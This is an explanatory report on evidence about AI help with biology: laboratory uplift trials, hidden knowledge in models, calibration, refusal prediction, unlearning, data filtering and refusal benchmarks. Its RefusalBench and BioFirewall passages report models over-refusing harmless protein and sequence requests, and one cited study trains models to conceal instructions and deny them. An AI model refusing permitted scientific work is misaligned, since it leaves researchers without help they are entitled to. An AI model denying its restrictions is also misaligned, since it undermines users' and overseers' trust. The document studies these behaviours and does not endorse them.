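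Between the second and eighth weeks, participants with models became less likely to believe the models were helping, while those without became more convinced that a model would have helped. Both groups rated YouTube as their most useful resource, ahead of any single model. Participants who wrote more to the models were not significantly more successful at growing cells, though the data don't rule out an effect. Four in ten of those with models never uploaded an image, even though judging the health of cells depends heavily on looking at them.

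Participants didn't have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or combine their separate tasks into one continuous project, so success in the trial would not show that somebody could make a virus alone. The results also don't give an upper limit on current risk, because AI companies have replaced every model the participants used. One of the trial's co-authors, writing for METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models, says the trial took four people more than a year of dedicated work. The co-author thinks the main obstacle to more such trials is a shortage of people who can run them, rather than money.

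### Wrong advice in the transcripts

Some people took the result as confirmation that biology depends on practical skill that no text can supply. Others thought the models hadn't been good enough. Joe Torres, one of the trial's authors, gives some support to the second view in Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, recalling that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong".

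In November 2026, a team from SecureBio and RAND tried to separate the two explanations by going through the participants' conversations with the models. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, concentrate on the DNA task because its first part needs no laboratory skill. Participants had to work out which of the supplied pieces of DNA belonged together and which method would join them. Anyone who got either of these wrong was certain to fail. The researchers expected models to give correct advice if users supplied enough context, and they could check each participant's choice in their laboratory notebook.

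This part looked easy in the original study because 56 of the 60 people in the model group who requested any materials were counted as having requested the right ones. But many of them had asked for several pieces, only some of which were correct, so Rodriguez and colleagues looked at what each person used in their last attempt.

| How far people with models got in the DNA task | Number | Share of 77 |
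|---|---|---|
| Never requested materials | 17 | 22% |
| Used the wrong pieces of DNA | 27 | 35% |
| Used the right pieces but the wrong method | 4 | 5% |
| Used the right pieces and method but did not succeed | 17 | 22% |
| Succeeded | 12 | 16% |

On the original count, 12 of the 56 people with the right materials succeeded, about 21%, which suggests that most of them failed during the lab work. On the new count, 12 of 29 succeeded, or 41%. If all 60 participants had made the right choices and succeeded at that rate, about 25 would have finished the task instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, because the people who chose correctly may also have been more careful workers.

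The models recommended unsuitable pieces of DNA or an unsuitable method for joining them, and Hong and colleagues also found invented or incorrect genetic sequences and wrong chemicals in the advice. A novice has little chance of spotting such mistakes, because a wrong sequence looks much like a right one and the laboratory result arrives days later, when a failure could have several other causes. The notebooks show that 31 people made a choice in their last attempt that would make it fail. Some of them may have misunderstood or ignored good advice, so bad advice may not explain every failure.

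These results don't show that the models lacked the relevant knowledge. Participants often struggled to get accurate answers about the DNA task, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that the 2025 models handled poor prompts much worse than models from 2026. For example, a beginner might ask which pieces to use without giving their sequences or describing the intended product. An expert would include these details or notice that the answer had ignored them. A model that asks for the missing information could therefore help novices more, even if it had no more knowledge of biology.

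The team reports that 2026 models no longer make several of the consequential mistakes found in the transcripts, and expects greater uplift in future trials. This is reasonable, but better advice does not guarantee better laboratory work, because a novice still has to follow it. As the table shows, 17 people failed after making the right choices.

It is also less clear why people with models did no better than people without them. Wrong advice explains why the models failed to help, but the control group had to choose the same pieces of DNA without AI advice. Hong and colleagues found that the two groups requested correct materials at similar rates, but they used the counting method that later proved too generous. Only a recount of both groups could show whether the models made people's choices worse or had no effect on them.

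### Novices on computer-based tasks

Models help novices much more with work done entirely on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) tested novices on eight sets of biology questions and coding exercises, including the VCT, and compared those who had models with those who had only the internet. They report that the group with models was 4.16 times as accurate (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87).

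That figure is easy to misread because its interval is for an *odds ratio*, which divides the odds of a right answer in one group by the odds in the other. After statistical adjustment, accuracy was about 5% without models and just over 17% with them, so people with models gave right answers about three and a half times as often but still got most questions wrong. The improvement is large, and even the lower end of the interval would be a clear benefit.

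The gain varied considerably by task. In one coding exercise, the group with models scored 0.778 out of 1 and the control group 0.167. On a set of long-form virology questions, the group with models scored slightly lower than the control group, at 0.534 against 0.582, though the difference could be due to chance. The internet may already contain most of what is needed to write a long answer, or a fluent, confident model may have misled people into writing long answers built on a mistake. We can't tell which happened from the study's scores alone.

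Novices with models did better than experts on three of the four tests for which Zhang and colleagues had expert scores, but the models often did better still on their own. On the VCT, according to Hindustan Times, assisted novices scored 28% and experts averaged 22%, while the latest models scored between 55% and 61% on their own, which the newspaper equates with the performance of teams of top virologists. The novices probably used older models than these, which were current in May 2026, so the comparison exaggerates how much lower models score when novices use them. On some of the other tests, assisted novices came close to the models' own scores or exceeded them.

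Still, o3 alone had reached 43.8% on the VCT in 2025, so older models can't easily account for the whole gap. Participants could match a model's score by copying its answers, so those who scored lower must have asked a different or less complete question, or changed good answers for worse ones. Such changes can lower a score sharply, because one wrong tick loses the whole mark for a question. Someone who started with o3's answers and made a third of the correct ones wrong would fall from about 44% to 29%, close to the novices' score.

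Novices often lack the knowledge to tell when the model is wrong, so they may follow bad advice or overrule good advice. A model's score on its own therefore overstates how much it helps many beginners. The laboratory trial suggests that this gap is larger in laboratory work, because a person has to describe what they see, carry out the advice by hand, and decide what to ask when it doesn't work.

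### Trained biologists and earlier trials

People with biological training should be better at asking questions and catching mistakes. The system card for Claude Mythos Preview (2026), the predecessor of Anthropic's Mythos 5, describes tests in which 33 PhD-level biologists worked on virology protocols and plans for catastrophic scenarios. Those with a model scored 0.64 out of 1, against 0.37 for those with only the internet, a statistically significant difference. But the evaluators judged none of the plans fully viable.

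These scores measure the quality of a written plan, not its chance of success. A plan that scores 0.64 could still fail because of one missing step. The ratio between the two scores is 1.73, lower than the 1.97 Anthropic reported in 2025 for experts who used Claude Opus 4.5 on a virus reconstruction task. The newer model didn't necessarily help less, because the tasks may have differed in difficulty, and with a control score of 0.37, even a perfect score with the model would give a ratio of only 2.7.

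Language models can mislead even trained people when a question lies outside their speciality. In *Foundation models may exhibit staged progression in novel CBRN threat disclosure* (2025), Kevin Esvelt describes a trial in which biologists with graduate training had to predict the consequences of mirror bacteria, hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of the molecules found in natural life. The participants were unfamiliar with the subject, and those who used a language model did slightly worse than those who didn't, though the difference was not significant. False statements by the model misled some of them, perhaps because a plausible claim about an organism that doesn't exist is hard to check against experience.

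In 2024, OpenAI tested a research version of GPT-4 with weaker safeguards, giving written tasks related to biological threats to 50 biology experts and 50 students. Access to the model raised the experts' accuracy by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale and the students' by 0.25, but neither result was statistically significant. The larger gain among experts fits the idea that knowledge helps people use a model well, though the trial was too small to establish this.

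In RAND's trial of the same year, described by Mouton, Lucas and Guest in *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, 36 participants, ranging from novices to experts, drafted plans for an attack. The trial found little difference between people with and without a model. One of the two models seemed to lower scores slightly and the other to raise them slightly. But the participants used the versions then available to the public, which sometimes refused to help, and some participants had trouble getting past the refusals. The trial therefore could not establish how much the same models would have helped with their safeguards off.

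The trials with trained biologists all used written work. None measured whether a model helps experienced people in the laboratory, where they could notice a failed experiment, describe it precisely and recognise a bad suggestion. Experts may have less to gain than novices because they already know more, but the novice trials suggest that experts would make better use of the model's help.

### The dispute over tacit knowledge

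Sceptics of AI-related biological risk make two arguments. The first is that the evidence for it is weak. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024), by Peppin and colleagues, reviewed the research then available, found much of it speculative or methodologically immature, and concluded that existing models did not appear to pose an immediate risk. The second argument is that making a weapon takes practical skill as well as information. Michael Imperiale, a microbiologist quoted by Hindustan Times, says that producing a virus takes more than putting genetic material into cells. A researcher has to know why a delicate experiment failed and how to fix the next one, which a textbook alone can't teach.

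In October 2026, SecureBio scientists Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak replied to the second argument in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*. They object that people use "tacit knowledge" for very different things, including muscle memory, knowledge held by a group that works together, and judgement that experts could write down but seldom do. They rank laboratory skills by how long they take to learn. Basic manual techniques take days with supervision or weeks without, they say, and a beginner can learn to recognise common failures within weeks or months. Learning to diagnose a failure that no manual describes takes years. They accept that this ability is a real barrier, but argue that the simplest forms of misuse don't require it.

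Jia and colleagues argue that the basics are easy to learn, citing the roughly 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences that American institutions awarded in 2022 and the 7,500 students who enter an annual competition in engineering biological systems. These figures show that many people can learn laboratory work, but they are weaker evidence about people working alone, since most students have teachers, tested instructions and someone nearby who has made the same mistakes.

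Active Site's trial is a better test, because nobody taught its participants how to do the tasks. More than half of the participants who had only the internet learned to grow cells in eight weeks. Hong and colleagues had expected far fewer, because the work depends on sterile technique and on judging cells by eye, which people traditionally learn from a mentor. This result supports Jia and colleagues. Much of the necessary skill may come from practice and video, which could also explain why both groups valued YouTube highly. But only about 6% of all participants completed the three core tasks, even though they were given a working laboratory and materials, so completing the whole sequence was evidently much harder than learning the basics separately.

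The transcripts make it harder to attribute that low figure to a lack of tacit knowledge. In the DNA task, 31 of the 60 people who requested materials failed because of choices that they could have made correctly at a desk. Those choices required explicit knowledge, which models can supply. Newer models supply it more reliably, according to Rodriguez and colleagues. Yet more than half of the people who made the right choices still failed. They may have lacked skill or time, or received bad advice about a later step.

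Repeating the trial with newer models would show whether better advice leads to more successes, but not how much of the remaining difficulty lies in practical skill. To find that out, researchers could give a third group correct written instructions from an expert. If these participants also failed, better advice from a model would be unlikely to help much.

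## Experiments on what a model holds, what it says and what was removed

In the laboratory trial, novices sometimes got wrong answers because they asked incomplete questions. A model can also fail on a complete question even when it has learned the answer. To study such failures directly, researchers need to examine the calculations inside a model, so they usually work with smaller models that anyone can download.

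### Knowledge that never reaches the answer

A language model writes in *tokens*, pieces of text about as long as a word or part of one. Before writing each token, the model calculates the probability of every possible next token. Multiplying the probabilities of all the tokens in an answer gives the probability that the model will write that answer. To calculate these probabilities, the model first produces long lists of numbers, called its *internal states*, which can contain information that has little effect on the answer.

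Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, measured how much factual knowledge stays inside in this way. They collect many possible answers to a question, some correct and some incorrect, and give each one a score. They then take every possible pair of a correct and an incorrect answer and count how often the correct one scores higher:

K = pairs ranked correctly ÷ (number of correct answers × number of incorrect answers)

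K is 1 if every correct answer scores higher than every incorrect one, and about 0.5 if the scores are random. The researchers calculate K once using scores from the model's outputs and once using scores from its internal states. If K is clearly higher for the internal states, the model has hidden knowledge.

In an invented example, someone asks who wrote an obscure novel. The right answer is Anna Berg, who also published as A. M. Berg.

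| Candidate answer | Correct? | Score from outputs | Score from internal states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karl Lund | No | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Anna Berg | Yes | 0.20 | 0.70 |
| Eva Holm | No | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| Nils Dahl | No | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| A. M. Berg | Yes | 0.01 | 0.35 |

Two correct and three incorrect answers make six pairs. On the output scores, Anna Berg ranks above Eva Holm and Nils Dahl, and A. M. Berg ranks above none of the incorrect answers, so K is 2/6, or 0.33. On the internal scores, Anna Berg ranks above all three incorrect answers and A. M. Berg ranks above two, so K is 5/6, or 0.83. A user who asked this model would usually get the answer Karl Lund, although Anna Berg has the highest internal score.

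The internal scores come from a *probe*, a simple statistical classifier that uses the model's internal states to predict whether an answer is correct. The researchers trained it on separate questions, mostly ones the model could already answer, so that it couldn't learn the test answers. They scored the outputs in three ways, using the model's probability of writing the answer, that probability adjusted for length, and its probability of replying "True" when asked whether the answer was correct. They compared the probe with whichever of these did best.

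The study used three models with 7 to 9 billion *parameters*, the adjustable numbers in which a model stores what it learns. Each of the roughly 1,700 questions was about a person's spouse, a product's maker, a musician's record label or a book's author. Each model wrote 1,000 answers to every question, another AI model marked them, and the researchers added the correct answer if it was missing. The probe ranked more pairs correctly for every model and every type of question. K was 40% higher on average, equivalent to a rise from 0.50 to 0.70. The gap was 57% for Google's Gemma but 14% for Meta's Llama, so a result for one model does not reliably predict the result for another.

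One of the real questions asked which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus, but BMW makes an engine that is also called the B58. Gemma gave "BMW" a probability of 76% and "Volvo" about 1%. The probabilities of writing each answer ranked three of the eight pairs correctly, the model's own checks of each answer ranked five correctly, and the probe ranked all eight correctly.

On 56% of the questions, none of a model's 1,000 answers was correct. On 7.2% of all questions, this happened even though the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one. So in about one in eight of the cases with no correct answers, the model seems to have learned the fact but never gave it. The true share could be lower, because the probe could sometimes rank the correct answer first by luck when there were few wrong ones.

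However, the probe can only identify a correct answer that it is given. When the researchers used it to choose among the 1,000 answers, accuracy rose only from 21.2% to 23.7%. It would have reached 32.0% if the correct answer had always been among the candidates. This kind of hidden knowledge is therefore of limited use to someone who doesn't already have the answer.

Better questioning might also bring out more of the knowledge and narrow the gap, while a better probe might find more hidden knowledge and widen it. All the questions were about general facts, not biology, and the models were small. We therefore can't use the 40% figure to estimate how much a leading model conceals when it gives poor advice on a failed experiment, a task that depends on judgement as well as facts.

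### Whether a model knows what it knows

If a model sometimes fails to produce what it has learned, and often lacks the answer altogether, users need it to be well calibrated so that they can tell when to distrust it. Suppose a model answers 100 biology questions, claiming 90% confidence on 50 of them and 60% on the other 50. If it is well calibrated, it will get about 45 of the first group and 30 of the second right. If it gets 35 and 20 right, its accuracy is 70% and 40%, 20 percentage points below its stated confidence in both groups. Researchers average these gaps, weighting each by the size of its group, and call the result the *expected calibration error*, which is 0.20 in this example.

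This model is overconfident, but its confidence is still useful because its higher-confidence answers are right more often. A model that gave 55% confidence on every question and got 55% right would have a calibration error of zero, but its confidence wouldn't help anyone decide which answers to trust. Researchers therefore also measure *discrimination*, how well a model's confidence separates its successes from its failures. A common measure is the probability that a randomly chosen success received higher confidence than a randomly chosen failure, where 0.5 is no better than chance.

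Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, tested how well models predict their own success. In the first experiment, models estimated their chance of completing each of 1,140 short programming tasks before trying it. The researchers switched off the private reasoning that some models do before they reply, since a model could otherwise solve the task first and then "predict" the result. All the models were overconfident, but most were better than chance at telling the tasks they would complete from those they would fail. Newer and larger models were generally no better at telling them apart, although Claude models showed a trend towards improvement.

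In a second experiment, models were offered nine programming contracts in a row and could accept or decline each one, earning $1 for each success and losing $1 for each failure. The researchers chose contracts that each model had a 50% chance of completing, so a model that accepted everything would break even on average. Every model's average estimate of its chance of success stayed above 50%, even after it had seen its own failures. But Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 earned considerably more as they went on, mainly by declining more contracts. They became only slightly better at telling which ones they could complete.

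In the third experiment, ten models updated their estimates after each step of about 500 longer programming tasks. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident on average as they worked, although Barkan and colleagues had expected the estimates to improve as the models gained information about a task. Models that reasoned before answering did no better than the others. If models behave similarly in laboratory work, they may give a novice more reassurance several weeks into a failing experiment than at the start. But programming differs from biology in many ways, and the newest models in the study, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, are no longer the leading ones.

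Models may be better at judging how much they know about a subject. In *Do Large Language Models Know How Much They Know?*, Prato, Huang and colleagues (2025) asked models to list everything they knew about particular topics and checked whether they recalled too much, too little or the right amount. They report that all the models they tested, if large enough, showed an understanding of how much they knew. This is consistent with the programming results, since a model can recall the right number of facts about a topic and still misjudge whether it can use them.

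Some questions have no good answer, and the model should say so or ask for more information. The novices' incomplete questions about DNA were of this kind. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 sets of questions, including questions with false premises, missing details and answers that nobody knows. Larger models were little better at abstaining. Extra training in reasoning reduced models' ability to abstain by 24% on average, even in mathematics and science.

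A model that answers such a question anyway may still contain a signal that something is wrong. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, a 2025 study of unsolvable problems, reports that reasoning models have an internal understanding of whether a problem can be solved but do not abstain when it can't. *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026) tested this more closely in mathematics, training one probe to detect whether a problem was solvable and another to detect whether the model would call it solvable. Both probes worked well above chance in every model, and they relied on different patterns in the internal states. This is similar to hidden knowledge, except that the model leaves out a warning instead of a fact. Developers might therefore be able to train models to admit more of their limits without teaching them anything new about the subject.

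Evidence from biology is more limited. The poor calibration that Anthropic reported for Claude Mythos 5.2 concerned the novelty of ideas, not established facts. OpenAI's Bio-Probe is a more direct test of calibration, but a very small one, with 21 unpublished results.

### Asking a model about its own restrictions

A user who gets a vague answer might ask the model whether it is withholding something, but the model often lacks the information to answer. Safety classifiers run outside the model and can block a request before it gets there. If a classifier stops a reply partway through, the model receives no information about this unless the developer's system adds a note to the conversation. The model may be able to repeat public information about its developer's classifiers, but that doesn't show what happened to a particular request.

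Models are in a better position to describe refusals they write themselves, because the same parameters produce the refusal and the description. But developers train both, and could train a model to be open about its restrictions, deny them or avoid the subject. Users would have trouble telling an honest denial from a trained one.

In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025), researchers trained a model to follow coded instructions hidden in a user's message, such as a harmless instruction to give overly thorough descriptions. When asked what the code meant, the model replied that it wasn't aware of any constraints or hidden instructions. The researchers also trained other models to keep a particular word or the user's gender secret, and found traces of these secrets in the models' internal states. The traces were much stronger for the word than for the user's gender, so even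 someone who can look inside a model may miss a secret. The researchers built these models to conceal things, so the results aren't evidence that commercial models do the same, but they are a good reason not to accept a model's denial as proof that it has no restrictions.

*Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?* (Gondil, 2026) tested whether models can predict their own refusals. Gondil wrote or selected 300 requests on ten sensitive topics, ranging from clearly safe to clearly harmful, and phrased each in three ways. Each model first predicted whether it would refuse a request, then received the same request in a new conversation that did not include its prediction. Gondil also grouped the requests by how often each model refused them.

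| Model | All requests | Nearly always answered | Usually answered | Usually refused | Nearly always refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 93.0% | 93.8% | 75.0% | 75.0% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 95.7% | 98.8% | 77.8% | 78.8% | 96.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 88.9% | 96.4% | 66.0% | 69.1% | 95.8% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 80.0% | 68.7% | 55.6% | 66.7% | 98.9% |

The models were good at predicting whether they would refuse a request in clear cases, but much worse when their behaviour changed with the wording. Llama far too often predicted that it would refuse requests it went on to answer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was very well calibrated, with a calibration error of 0.017 compared with Llama's 0.216. GPT-5.2 made 80% of its mistakes at the highest level of confidence, so its confidence gave little warning of them.

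These results are less impressive than they look, because someone with no access to a model could also do well. Gondil reports refusal rates of 0.3% for borderline requests and 57% for likely harmful ones. Assuming models answered all the safer requests and refused all the clearly harmful ones, a person who predicted refusal for only the likely and clearly harmful requests would be right about 93% of the time. That equals Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy and exceeds that of GPT-5.2 and Llama. The comparison is rough because refusal rates differ between models, but a model could reach such scores by judging how harmful a request looks, without any special insight into its own behaviour.

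Partial refusals are a bigger problem for a user who gets a vague answer. In the main results, Gondil counts a reply as a refusal if it mostly declines but offers some help. If only complete refusals count, GPT-5.2's accuracy in predicting its own behaviour falls from 88.9% to 56.8%, while Llama's hardly changes. GPT-5.2's accuracy depends heavily on the definition of a refusal because it often declined one part of a request and helped with another.

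Gondil concludes that truly ambiguous requests are rare, because almost none had a refusal rate between 40% and 60%. But each request had three phrasings, so the possible rates were normally 0%, about 33%, about 67% and 100%, and the design could hardly have found any in that range. The study has a single author, and none of its ten topics was biology. Weapons was among the harder topics, with accuracy between 85.6% and 91.9%, though GPT-5.2 did worse on hate speech and fraud.

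Predicting a refusal is also easier than explaining one. A model might correctly expect to decline a question about a pathogen but be wrong about whether it knows the answer or why its developer trained it to decline. The experiment also does not deal separately with provider blocks, which cause many of the refusals that users of products such as Claude Fable 5 see in biology. Even if a model could predict its own refusals perfectly, it might tell a user that it will answer a request that a classifier then blocks.

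### WMDP and unlearning

Developers can also create knowledge gaps on purpose. Researchers often measure the result with the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) benchmark, whose biology part has about 1,200 multiple-choice questions with four options each. Subject experts wrote questions about harmless knowledge closely related to biological threats, so that researchers could publish the test without publishing anything dangerous. They assumed that a model that knows a lot about dangerous material will also know the related material. But a model could know the related science well and still lack the dangerous knowledge, or the practical skill to use it.

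*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) found a further problem with the multiple-choice format. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the biology questions, while random guessing scores 25%, so a model that scores 46% might know a fair amount of biology or none. The researchers made two stricter versions of the test. For one, they removed every question that three other models could answer correctly from the options alone, leaving 868. The other has 1,076 questions and measures the probability the model assigns to each answer separately, without showing it the options together. This makes it harder for the model to pick an answer because it looks different from the rest.

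WMDP also comes with material for unlearning, including about 24,000 scientific papers close to hazardous subjects and a larger collection of general biology papers. Ordinary training changes a model's parameters so that the text it reads becomes more probable. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) mentions, in its review of methods, a simple form of unlearning that changes the parameters in the opposite direction for text the model is meant to forget. Another method, circuit breaking, trains the model so that hazardous text no longer produces the internal states it used to, while harmless text still does. With both methods, researchers hope the WMDP score will fall towards 25% while scores on other subjects stay the same.

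Chen and colleagues and *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) both report that knowledge a model appears to have unlearned has often proved recoverable. A low WMDP score after unlearning is therefore good evidence that the model no longer answers such questions correctly when asked normally, but weak evidence that the knowledge is gone. Unlearning can also damage useful abilities, so the score may fall partly because the model has become worse in general.

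### Filtering the training data

O'Brien and colleagues tried to prevent models from learning the material. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens of text. The models differed only in what the researchers had removed from the data, so differences in their scores should mostly come from the filtering. In many studies of commercial models, researchers can't make this comparison because the developer hasn't released an unfiltered version.

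The team used an AI model to list about 6,000 terms from the WMDP papers. Their strong filter removed every document containing at least two of these terms, which came to 8.4% of the documents in the main stage of training and 9.4% in a shorter final stage. This blunt method must have removed a lot of harmless biology. A lighter version ran a small classifier on the flagged documents and restored those classified as harmless. The team replaced the removed documents with other text, so every model trained on the same amount.

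| Training data | Stricter WMDP, multiple choice | Stricter WMDP, answers scored separately | MMLU, general knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% |
| Strong filter throughout | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% |
| Strong filter, then lighter filter in the final stage | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% |
| Random guessing | 25% | 25% | 25% |

Guessing earns 25%, so the score above 25% better indicates how much knowledge the filter removed. On the multiple-choice version, the strong filter reduced this margin from 18.0 to 10.4 points, a loss of 42%. On the version with separately scored answers, it removed the whole margin. Depending on the format, the same model can therefore appear to have kept more than half of the relevant knowledge or none of it. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that models learn general tricks for multiple-choice questions, which would explain some of the remaining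 margin. Some of it could also be real knowledge that the model can use only when it sees the alternatives.

The loss of general knowledge was small. The strong filter lowered the score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, by 1.7 points. Some loss was likely because MMLU includes virology and other biology. With the lighter filter in the final stage, the MMLU score hardly changed, and the average over four general tests rose slightly. The two filtered models' WMDP scores are too close to show which filter removed more hazardous knowledge.

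Next, the researchers tested whether the filtered models could use the missing facts if someone supplied them. They had an AI model write 1,000 multiple-choice questions based on summaries of papers close to hazardous subjects. According to EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance*, a shorter account from the research group that led the study, the filtered model scored close to random guessing without the summaries. When it was given the relevant summary, it scored close to the unfiltered model. The filter had removed facts but left most of the model's ability to read and reason about biology.

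This limits what filtering can achieve for products that search the web, to a degree that depends on the information. O'Brien and colleagues point out that if a search tool can find the relevant text, a person could find it too, so the model may add little. A model can still help by explaining a difficult paper or connecting several papers. EleutherAI also sees a possible advantage, since a developer could train one filtered model and give only vetted users access to a database of the missing material, as a form of trusted access.

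The team also tried to replace knowledge with errors. They had an AI model rewrite the WMDP papers with false information, in one version subtly enough that a non-expert wouldn't notice, and added the rewritten papers to the training data. This worked no better than filtering and often raised the WMDP scores of filtered models. The researchers suspect that even false biology made the models more familiar with the subject's language, which helped them guess. They also think that altering documents one at a time gave the models no coherent set of false beliefs. The experiment therefore gives little reason to think a developer could easily make a model confidently wrong about a whole field by training it on false papers, though more careful methods might work better.

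Chen and colleagues' study for Anthropic covered chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons as well as biological ones. The team trained pairs of models, one on ordinary data and the other on data from which a small classifier had removed harmful documents. At the chosen setting, filtering lowered the score on WMDP questions from 33.7% to 30.8%. Anthropic describes this as a 33% reduction because it counts only the margin above random guessing, which fell from 8.7 to 5.8 points. Scores on general knowledge, prose and code did not fall significantly. The unfiltered model had little hazardous knowledge by this measure, so we can't infer from the study how much a similar filter would remove from a leading model.

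A large model with written instructions was the best classifier at recognising harmful documents in a set of AI-written examples. It was too expensive to run on all the training data, so the team used it to check what the small classifier had flagged. Filtering with this combination slightly increased the WMDP score instead of lowering it. Chen and colleagues think that real training documents differed too much from the AI-written examples. A developer's statement that its filter performed well in tests is therefore weaker evidence than a comparison of models trained with and without the filter.

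More precise filters may lose less harmless material. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) describes a method that removes individual tokens instead of whole documents, so a model can still learn from the rest of a textbook that contains one dangerous passage. Its experiments suggest that even a fairly inaccurate classifier can work if it removes text more readily and the model trains for long enough. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) cites experiments by Rathi and Radford in which filtering reduced performance on the targeted subject more in larger models. The largest model tested had only 1.8 billion parameters, however, and a far more capable model might infer some of the missing facts from the science that remains.

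Developers already filter the training data of specialised biology models, which learn from genetic or protein sequences instead of ordinary text. Evo 2's developers left out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, which include animals, plants and fungi. ESM3-open's developers left out a large set of viral proteins. Both teams disclosed this, so a researcher who gets poor results on a human virus knows to check whether the missing data is the cause. Developers of general language models have disclosed less. O'Brien and colleagues found in 2025 that several companies mentioned filtering harmful material, but none said precisely what it had removed, how much, or how well the filter had worked.

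### What a low score shows

A model that scores 25% on WMDP may never have learned the material, or may have learned it and then gone through unlearning. If the developer filtered the training data and an otherwise identical unfiltered model does much better, the filtered model most likely never learned the facts tested. It may still know other hazardous material that the filter missed, and it may reason well about facts that a user or search tool provides. After unlearning, a model could get the same score whether or not it still has the knowledge.

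Supplying the missing text can help show whether a model lacks information or can't use it. In O'Brien and colleagues' experiment, filtered models answered most of the questions they had previously failed once they could read the relevant summary. Models with circuit breaking still failed even though the summary contained the answer, so the training must have disrupted their ability to use it. An outsider could try a similar comparison on a commercial model, although a refusal or a provider block would invalidate it.

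For a model that has had no filtering or unlearning, a low score usually reflects missing knowledge. Gekhman and colleagues found signs of hidden knowledge in about one in eight of the questions that small models never answered correctly in 1,000 attempts. A wrong answer on a single attempt is weaker evidence of missing knowledge, because the model might answer correctly on the next one. These experiments do not yet allow a comparable estimate of hidden knowledge for questions about practical laboratory work, and asking the model whether it knows the answer is a poor substitute for measuring it.

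## Measurements of what deployed models refuse

Anyone with access to a commercial model can measure how often it refuses questions, without examining its internals or relying on its explanations. But the overall refusal rate doesn't show which questions the model refuses. Suppose two models each receive 100 harmless biology questions and 100 dangerous ones. The first refuses 10 of the harmless questions and 90 of the dangerous ones, while the second refuses 50 of each. Both have a refusal rate of 50%, but the second distinguishes dangerous questions from harmless ones no better than chance.

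Models with similar overall refusal rates can differ in how often they refuse harmless requests. *BioFirewall* (2026) reports a test in which models had to screen 200 biological sequences, half of them stand-ins for toxins and half harmless. Claude Sonnet 5 refused 94 (47%) and Claude Opus 4.8 refused 89 (44.5%), but Sonnet 5 refused 37 of the harmless sequences and Opus 4.8 only 18. Screening is also defensive work, so a refusal was arguably unhelpful even when the sequence stood for a toxin.

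Researchers call the needless refusal of harmless requests *over-refusal*. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) describes XSTest as the first test devoted to it. XSTest used 250 handwritten safe requests to show that models refuse harmless questions that superficially resemble dangerous ones. For example, a question about how to kill a frozen computer program is harmless but contains an alarming word. A later test, OR-Bench, had 80,000 requests and covered 32 models. The models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones. Neither test compared scientific requests that described the same task at different levels of biological risk.

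### Matched requests in RefusalBench

Weidener and colleagues wrote 47 sets of three requests about designing proteins on a computer. The requests in a set describe the same task but concern different proteins. In one set, the task is to design a protein that binds tightly to a human protein in the first request, a protein from the tuberculosis bacterium in the second and a bacterial toxin in the third. The researchers call the three levels benign, borderline and dual-use. The third level covers toxins and the most tightly controlled pathogens, so this report uses the clearer name "high-risk".

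In May 2026, 19 models received each of the 141 requests five times, with the same short instruction to act as a helpful research assistant in computational biology. Three other AI models classified the replies by majority vote. Replies that openly declined or deflected the task counted as strict refusals. The refusal rate ranged from 0.1% for Meta's Llama 3.3 70B to 94.6% for Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6.

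To measure how well a model tells risky requests from harmless ones, the researchers used *Youden's J*, which comes from diagnostic medicine:

J = refusal rate for high-risk targets − refusal rate for harmless targets

J is 1 if a model refuses every high-risk request and no harmless ones. It is 0 if the model refuses both kinds equally often, and negative if it refuses harmless requests more often. The two invented models above have the same overall refusal rate, but J is 0.90 − 0.10 = 0.80 for the first and 0.50 − 0.50 = 0 for the second.

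| Model | Harmless targets refused | Borderline targets refused | High-risk targets refused | All requests refused | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 91.5% | 97.0% | 95.3% | 94.6% | 0.038 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6% | 96.2% | 100% | 90.9% | 0.234 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 33.3% | 91.5% | 100% | 75.0% | 0.667 |
| GPT-5.5 | 57.9% | 51.9% | 87.7% | 65.8% | 0.298 |
| Grok 4.20 | 3.0% | 54.0% | 81.7% | 46.3% | 0.787 |
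| GPT-5.4 Mini | 4.3% | 15.7% | 42.1% | 20.7% | 0.379 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 3.8% | 2.6% | 17.0% | 7.8% | 0.132 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.004 |

Grok 4.20 had the highest J of all 19 models, although six others refused more often. Kimi K2.6 refused the most and hardly distinguished between the levels. Ranking the models by refusal rate would put it first for safety, even though it refused nine in ten requests about ordinary human proteins.

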